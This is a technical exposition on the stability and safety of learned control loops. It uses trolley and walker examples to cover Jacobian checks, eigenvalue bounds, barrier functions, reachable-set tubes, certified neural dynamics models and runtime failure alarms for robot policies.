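This is a worst-case result, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove when it does not apply. If the learned loop is itself stable in the sense above, the extra cost is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the run. Pure imitation also works if the expert's states are spread out enough to show the response in every direction, provided the policies are smooth and the initial imitation error is small enough. The bound on the cost then grows only in proportion to H. But if the environment may be unstable without control, the cost can grow as 2^H, up to a fixed limit, for every policy, including ones with memory, as long as the state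 has enough variables.

In experiments on this construction, the error on held-out expert data fell during training, but the policy performed worse when run. Policies that executed four or eight actions at a time did much better than policies that chose a new action at every step. This is because there is no feedback to amplify a mistake during each batch of actions, and this environment is stable without control. In an unstable environment, running without feedback would be dangerous.

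### Checking a learned Jacobian against the real system

The most direct check is to disturb the real system slightly. This means running it for one step from x + hv and from x − hv, for some direction v of length 1, and dividing the difference between the results by 2h. The answer should be close to the learned Jacobian times v. Repeating this for each state variable measures the real system's whole Jacobian.

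The push must be neither too small nor too large, and the formula from the start of this section gives the trade-off, with ε now the measurement error. For the trolley, the second derivative is at most 0.28 in any direction. If the measured next state is accurate to 0.001, the best push is about 0.085, which makes each column of the measured Jacobian accurate to 0.024. With a push of 0.001, the error could be about 1. Averaging repeated runs reduces random measurement errors.

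Often the real system cannot be placed in an exact chosen state. One can instead take held-out pairs of recorded trajectories that pass close to each other, and compare how the gap between them changes with what the learned Jacobians predict. This detects derivative errors much better than comparing positions does. In the first ripple example, the states 0 and 0.001 end up 0.0005 apart in reality and 0.0025 apart in the model. The model's positions are off by at most 0.002, but the gap is wrong by a factor of five. As in Ko and colleagues' method, the gaps have to be larger than the noise. They also have to include the directions in which the system contracts, which may require pushing the system deliberately and measuring immediately afterwards.

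Suppose these tests show that the learned matrix Ĵ differs from the real Jacobian J by a matrix of norm at most ε. The Bauer-Fike theorem carries this error through to the eigenvalues. If Ĵ has a full set of eigenvectors, and V is the matrix with those eigenvectors as columns, every eigenvalue of J lies within

‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ ε

of an eigenvalue of Ĵ. For a normal matrix the factor in front of ε is 1, if the eigenvectors have length 1. For the trolley it is 3.3. Two columns with errors of up to 0.024 give a matrix error of at most 0.033, so the theorem allows a spectral radius of up to 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01. It cannot confirm that the trolley is stable.

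For strongly non-normal matrices the bound becomes very loose. Replacing one of the 0.9s in the earlier matrix M gives

```
| 0.9   10  |
|  0    0.8 |
```

whose eigenvectors are almost parallel. The factor is about 200, so an error of 0.001 allows a spectral radius of up to 1.1. By direct calculation, the worst that such an error can really do is raise it to about 0.96.

A better test is to work out how large an error would have to be to make the loop unstable. It uses the smallest factor by which zI − Ĵ scales any vector, minimised over all complex numbers z of absolute value 1. If Ĵ is stable and ε is below this minimum, J is stable too. The minimum for the trolley is 0.064, well above 0.033, so the measurements do establish stability at the origin. For the non-normal matrix, the minimum is 0.002.

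Along a moving trajectory, the error in the learned Jacobian enters at every step. Suppose that error has norm at most ε, and that the product of any k consecutive learned Jacobians along the trajectory has norm at most K qᵏ. Then the product of the corresponding real Jacobians has norm at most K(q + Kε)ᵏ, so small deviations still shrink to zero if ε is below (1 − q)/K. With the constants found earlier for the trolley's matrix, q = 0.9 and K = 1.80, the limit is 0.056. This guarantee requires the error bound to hold at every state the trajectory visits, including untested ones.

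## Stability and safety are different properties

Stability concerns what happens to small deviations. A loop is safe if no trajectory from a chosen set of starting states ever reaches a state that its designers have declared bad, such as a collision. One way to prove safety is to find an invariant set that contains every starting state and no bad one. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) draws the same contrast, describing stability as driving a system to a point or a set and safety as never leaving a permitted set.

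### The four combinations

Suppose the same trolley must not go beyond p = 1.7. Its fixed point at the origin has spectral radius 0.9. If the trolley starts at rest at p = 1.5, it rolls back to the origin without ever moving outwards, so it is both stable and safe.

If the system starts at p = 0 with an outward velocity of 2, its next positions are 1, 1.58, 1.83 and 1.87, before it turns round and returns to the origin. The loop is as stable as before, but it is unsafe from this start. A purely linear calculation, using the Jacobian at the origin, gives a peak of only 1.51 and would have missed the violation.

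A stable loop can also be unsafe because it converges to the wrong place. Suppose the position sensor reads 2 units too low. The policy then brings the trolley to rest at p = 2, where the Jacobian is identical to the one at the origin without the sensor error. Starting at rest at p = 0, the trolley crosses the limit after about 20 steps and settles beyond it.

A loop can be unstable and still safe. An example is the plant x' = 1.2x + u with a policy that applies u = −1 when x is zero or positive and u = 1 when x is negative. The closed-loop map has derivative 1.2 everywhere except at the switch, so the distance between nearby states on the same side of zero grows by 20% a step. But a state between 0 and 2 moves to between −1 and 1.4, and negative states mirror this, so a trajectory that starts within 2 of zero stays within 2 of zero. The loop is therefore safe if the bad states are those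 beyond that range. For example, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 goes to −0.4, 0.52, −0.376 and 0.549.

With a policy that always returns zero, the same plant is unstable and unsafe. A state that starts at 0.01 exceeds 2 at step 30. The derivative is again 1.2, so the Jacobians do not distinguish this loop from the safe one.

A walker can be locally unstable without falling. SALSA-RL's two-legged walker kept walking even though its policy's spectral radius was mostly above 1. Jin, Kistemaker and colleagues (2021) report in *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* that simple mechanical walkers can have both stable and unstable phases within the same stride.

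### What a stability number leaves out

Moving the trolley's limit from 1.7 to 1.9 would make the run that peaks at 1.87 safe without changing any Jacobian. The sensor fault likewise changed where the trolley stopped but not the Jacobian at the stopping point. Someone therefore has to specify the unsafe states and the intended goal separately.

The matrix also describes only the dynamics that apply where it was computed. The earlier loop with a limited motor has spectral radius 0.7 at the origin, but it never returns there if pushed beyond 5. If a foot touches the ground or the software switches to a backup controller, the system follows a different map, which the old matrix does not describe.

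The linearisation also doesn't contain the size of future disturbances or of the largest one the loop can survive. Jin and colleagues tested whether stability measures predict this largest survivable disturbance. They simulated two-legged walkers going down a slope. They tried 2,800 combinations of slope and mass for a walker with pointed feet, and 728 combinations of slope and foot radius for one with round feet. They discarded every gait with a Floquet multiplier above 1 in absolute value. For the rest, they raised or lowered the floor under one step by increasing amounts until the walker could no longer complete 30 steps.

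For most of the measures, the correlation with the largest survivable disturbance differed between the two walkers. Describing the same walker by momenta instead of velocities also changed the correlation. The only measure that correlated strongly in every case was the factor by which a foot strike expands or shrinks a small volume of deviations. So although a Floquet multiplier below 1 shows that a gait recovers from tiny disturbances, it is a poor guide to the largest disturbance the gait can survive.

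### From a contraction rate to a safety margin

A growth rate does yield a safety margin if it is a contraction rate that holds throughout a region and the disturbances have a known bound. The earlier estimate of d/(1 − q), for a loop that contracts by a factor q per step under disturbances of size at most d, comes from following the distance e(t) between the disturbed trajectory and the undisturbed one. At each step, e(t+1) is at most q e(t) + d, and repeating this gives

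e(t) ≤ qᵗ e(0) + (1 − qᵗ) d/(1 − q).

The right side is a weighted average of e(0) and d/(1 − q), so the distance never exceeds the larger of the two. Control engineers call this an input-to-state bound.

With d = 0.02 and q = 0.9, a disturbed trajectory and an undisturbed one that start together never separate by more than 0.2. If the undisturbed trajectory stays at least 0.5 away from every bad state, the disturbed one stays at least 0.3 away. With q = 0.99 the bound is 2, which is larger than the 0.5 margin and so doesn't guarantee that the disturbed trajectory avoids the bad states.

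This formula uses the distance in which the loop contracts. For ordinary distance, Tsukamoto and colleagues multiply d/(1 − q) by a factor that depends on how unevenly the contraction metric weighs different directions. For the norm used earlier for the trolley, the factor is 6.9. A gust that changes the velocity by up to w per step can therefore move the trolley by at most 69w, as long as the trolley's state stays in the ellipse where q = 0.9 holds. This bound is safe but loose, since the worst gust in the linear loop, a steady one, moves the trolley by 10w.

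The spectral radius cannot replace q. The matrix M has both eigenvalues at 0.9 and an off-diagonal entry of 10. A steady push of size d on its second variable drives the first to 1,000d, whereas using the spectral radius as q would give a bound of only 10d.

The bound also covers errors in a learned model. If the model contracts at rate q and its one-step predictions are wrong by at most ε, the real trajectory stays within ε/(1 − q) of the model's. The model's derivatives do not have to match the real ones, provided the model contracts throughout the region and the error bound holds there.

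### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is zero or positive at permitted states and negative at bad ones. For a loop that advances in steps, safety follows if, at every permitted state,

h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x),

for some γ between 0 and 1. The state may approach the edge of the permitted set, where h = 0, but each step can use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining margin. A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step until the state reaches one particular point. A barrier function may rise and fall indefinitely, so it also works for loops that never settle. For the switching loop with derivative 1.2, h = 2 − |x| satisfies the condition with γ = 0.5.

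In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a controller that satisfies it makes the permitted set asymptotically stable as well as invariant. This stability applies to the set as a whole, so motion inside it can still be unstable.

When the policy's own action would break the condition, a program can replace it with the nearest action that satisfies it. For the trolley, h = 1.7 − p would not work as a barrier, because a push changes the velocity first and the position only a step later. The barrier has to include the braking distance:

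h = 1.7 − p − (distance travelled under full braking).

From p = 0 with velocity 2, braking at full effort would stop the trolley at 1.5, so h starts at 0.2. The policy's first action leaves h at 0.03, so the program does not change it. The second action, braking with an effort of 0.66, would make h negative. The program raises the effort to 0.93, and the trolley stops at the limit of 1.7 instead of reaching 1.87.

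The method needs a model that predicts the braking distance correctly. If disturbances can lower h by an extra d at each step, then h can fall to −d/γ, by the same sum that gave d/(1 − q). With γ = 0.5 and d = 0.02, the state can overrun the limit by 0.04, so the designer should place the barrier at least 0.04 inside the limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives continuous-time conditions that keep a disturbed system in a slightly enlarged set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) also deals with barriers under disturbance.

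### Reachable sets, and a matrix with a proven error

The other direct approach is to compute every state the loop can reach from the starting states under every allowed disturbance. This set can rarely be computed exactly, so programs compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no bad state, the loop is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

Local linearisation is useful here because matrices are easy to apply to whole sets of states. A proof must also include the remainder, because the linear approximation is exact only with it. One can treat the remainder as a disturbance of known size.

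This can be done by hand for the trolley starting at p = 0 with velocity 0.5. The matrix at the origin predicts a peak position of 0.378. As long as the neuron's input 0.1p + 0.6v stays between −0.3 and 0.3, tanh differs from the straight line by at most 0.0087. That error acts like a gust, and a gust of size w moves the linear loop's position by at most 10w. The input does stay in that range, since it starts at 0.3 and, even with the worst possible errors, stays below 0.16 in size from the next step on. The trolley therefore never goes beyond 0.378 + 0.087 = 0.465. Its true peak is 0.384.

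*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) automates such calculations along a planned trajectory. The program linearises the dynamics at each planned step and bounds the linearisation error over a box of nearby states and actions. It adds this error bound to the external disturbances and propagates both through the time-varying matrices to get a tube around the plan. The box must contain the tube, but the tube's width depends on the box, so the program alternates between recomputing the two while it improves the plan and the feedback.

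For dynamics written as equations, the program bounds the remainder using the range of the second derivatives over the box. For a neural network, it uses linear lower and upper bounds from CROWN, the method that the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN builds on. It then subtracts the Jacobian's prediction from each bound to get the range of the remainder.

| System | State variables | Time per iteration | Length of one control step |
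|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 20 ms | 150 ms |
| Eight coupled quadrotors | 96 | 88 ms | 100 ms |
| Learned model of pushing a T-shaped block | 5 | 762 ms | 1,000 ms |

The largest test had 14 coupled quadrotors, with 168 state variables in total and a planning horizon of 25 steps. All 100 simulated runs with adversarial disturbances stayed in the tube.

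Including the remainder widened the satellite's tubes by only 4%. It roughly doubled the width of the tubes for the learned pushing model, but it was necessary there, because simulated trajectories escaped from the tube when Fang and colleagues left the remainder out and all stayed inside when they included it.

Fang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the tube contains every trajectory if the program finds a solution that satisfies all the constraints. The times in the table are for one iteration, and the experiments allowed up to 100, so a controller that runs a single iteration per step does not automatically have the guarantee. The method also assumes that the disturbances stay within known limits and that the controller has access to the full state. For the pushing task, the proof applies only to the learned model because it does not account for the model's error. They leave bounds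 for planning with frequent contacts to future work.

In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) bound the error that Fang and colleagues leave out. They prove that a network stays within ε of the true dynamics at every state in a region. Their program divides the region into boxes and, in each box, replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation, using the Jacobian at the centre, plus a proven bound on the remainder. A network verifier then searches for a state where the network could differ from the true dynamics by more than ε. If it finds one, the program checks that state against the true dynamics and splits the box if the apparent violation was due to the remainder bound.

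On ten benchmark systems with one to seven dimensions, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons, this took between 0.35 and 95 seconds on an ordinary processor. The SMT solver dReal finished only two of the ten within an hour. Larger networks can take far longer. Comparing two networks that model the Lorenz system, with 4.2 million and 67,000 parameters, took 89 hours.

The program also checked a network that predicts 50 steps of a simple system at once. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, yet the program found 29 places where a prediction was off by more than 0.1. It certified the other 99% of the region, so a controller could still rely on the model there. The method needs guaranteed linear bounds on the true dynamics, usually derived from equations, so it cannot certify a robot model from recorded data alone.

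### Alarms during operation

When a proof is unavailable or rests on assumptions that fail in use, a spectral radius or growth rate could serve as an alarm. Either takes little computation, and a high growth rate can appear while the deviation is still small. But in SALSA-RL, high values appeared during normal walking as well as before the lander's crash, so an alarm's usefulness depends on how many failures it misses and how often it goes off when nothing is wrong.

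The state of the Lorenz system circles one of two regions and switches between them irregularly. Weather researchers have measured how well a growth rate forecasts these switches. They used a method called breeding, which runs a slightly displaced copy of the system alongside the original. Every eight time steps, the method records how much the gap between the two has grown, then rescales the gap. *Breeding and predictability in coupled Lorenz models* calls the resulting forecasting rules "remarkably robust and precise".

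Lynch, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) tested the alarm on 1,065 orbits in *Breeding vectors in the phase space reconstructed from time series data*. The alarm went off when the gap grew by about two thirds within eight steps. It caught 374 of the 454 switches (82%) and went off on 38 of the 611 orbits without a switch (6.2%, though the paper's table prints 5.2%). When the alarm used only a recording of one variable, without the equations, it caught 84% and went off falsely on 13%. This second result may overstate the alarm's accuracy, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the rule after seeing which alarms were false.

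They also tried a plain threshold on the size of that variable, and on their data it forecast as well as the growth rate did. They prefer the growth rate because it applies to any system, whereas a threshold requires someone to discover which variable to watch. That is a fair reason to try the growth rate elsewhere.

The same alarm would be much less useful if failures were rare. In the Lorenz data, 43% of orbits ended in a switch. If 1% of a robot's episodes ended in failure, and the alarm still detected 82% of failures and went off in 6.2% of the other episodes, then 10,000 episodes would produce 82 correct alarms and 614 false ones.

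Estimating the spectral radius adds its own errors. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (Woo, 2026) studies feedback loops that affect one another, such as investment funds whose trades move the prices they respond to. Two loops with a gain of 0.5 each look stable when checked separately, but if each also feeds 0.6 of its signal into the other, the combined matrix has spectral radius 1.1. In simulations, a statistical test of whether the combined spectral radius had passed a limit gave false alarms 6.7% of the time when the true value was at the limit, against an intended 5%. It detected 25% of the smaller excesses tested and 85% of the larger ones. These rates describe how well the test detects that the spectral radius has passed the limit, which need not lead to a failure.

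Gait researchers have used a finite-time Lyapunov exponent to identify older people who are likely to fall. Jin and colleagues put its accuracy at 80% at best and warn that many people are still misclassified, some as likely to fall and others as unlikely to.

Most alarms for learned robot policies use signals other than spectral measures, and a spectral alarm would have to match their results. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses the policy network's internal activity. On a physical robot doing a stove task, it detected 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. On a task with cups, it detected all 6 failures at the second cup but none of the 4 at the first, where the attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

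A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In *PREFAIL* (2026), an existing monitor caught every failure in simulated lifting tasks, but only because it flagged every run. False-alarm rates can be hard to measure. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* gives none for its real robot, because five calibration runs were too few to set the threshold. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which checks whether a controller's certificate still holds, does not count alarms in undisturbed runs as false, because no one had verified that the certificate held there.

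Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, use guaranteed bounds instead of a statistical warning. Their program uses noisy measurements to compute a range that must contain the current state, then uses that range to monitor safety and detect faults. They demonstrate it on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. A monitor can compare this range directly with the safety limit, which it cannot do with a spectral radius, but computing the range requires a model and known limits on noise and disturbances.

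The right threshold depends on how much harm missed failures and false alarms would each cause. The two-signal monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* has a variant that raises an alarm on either signal alone. This variant warns earlier and catches more failures, but it also stops more runs that would have succeeded. The paper recommends it where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive objects.
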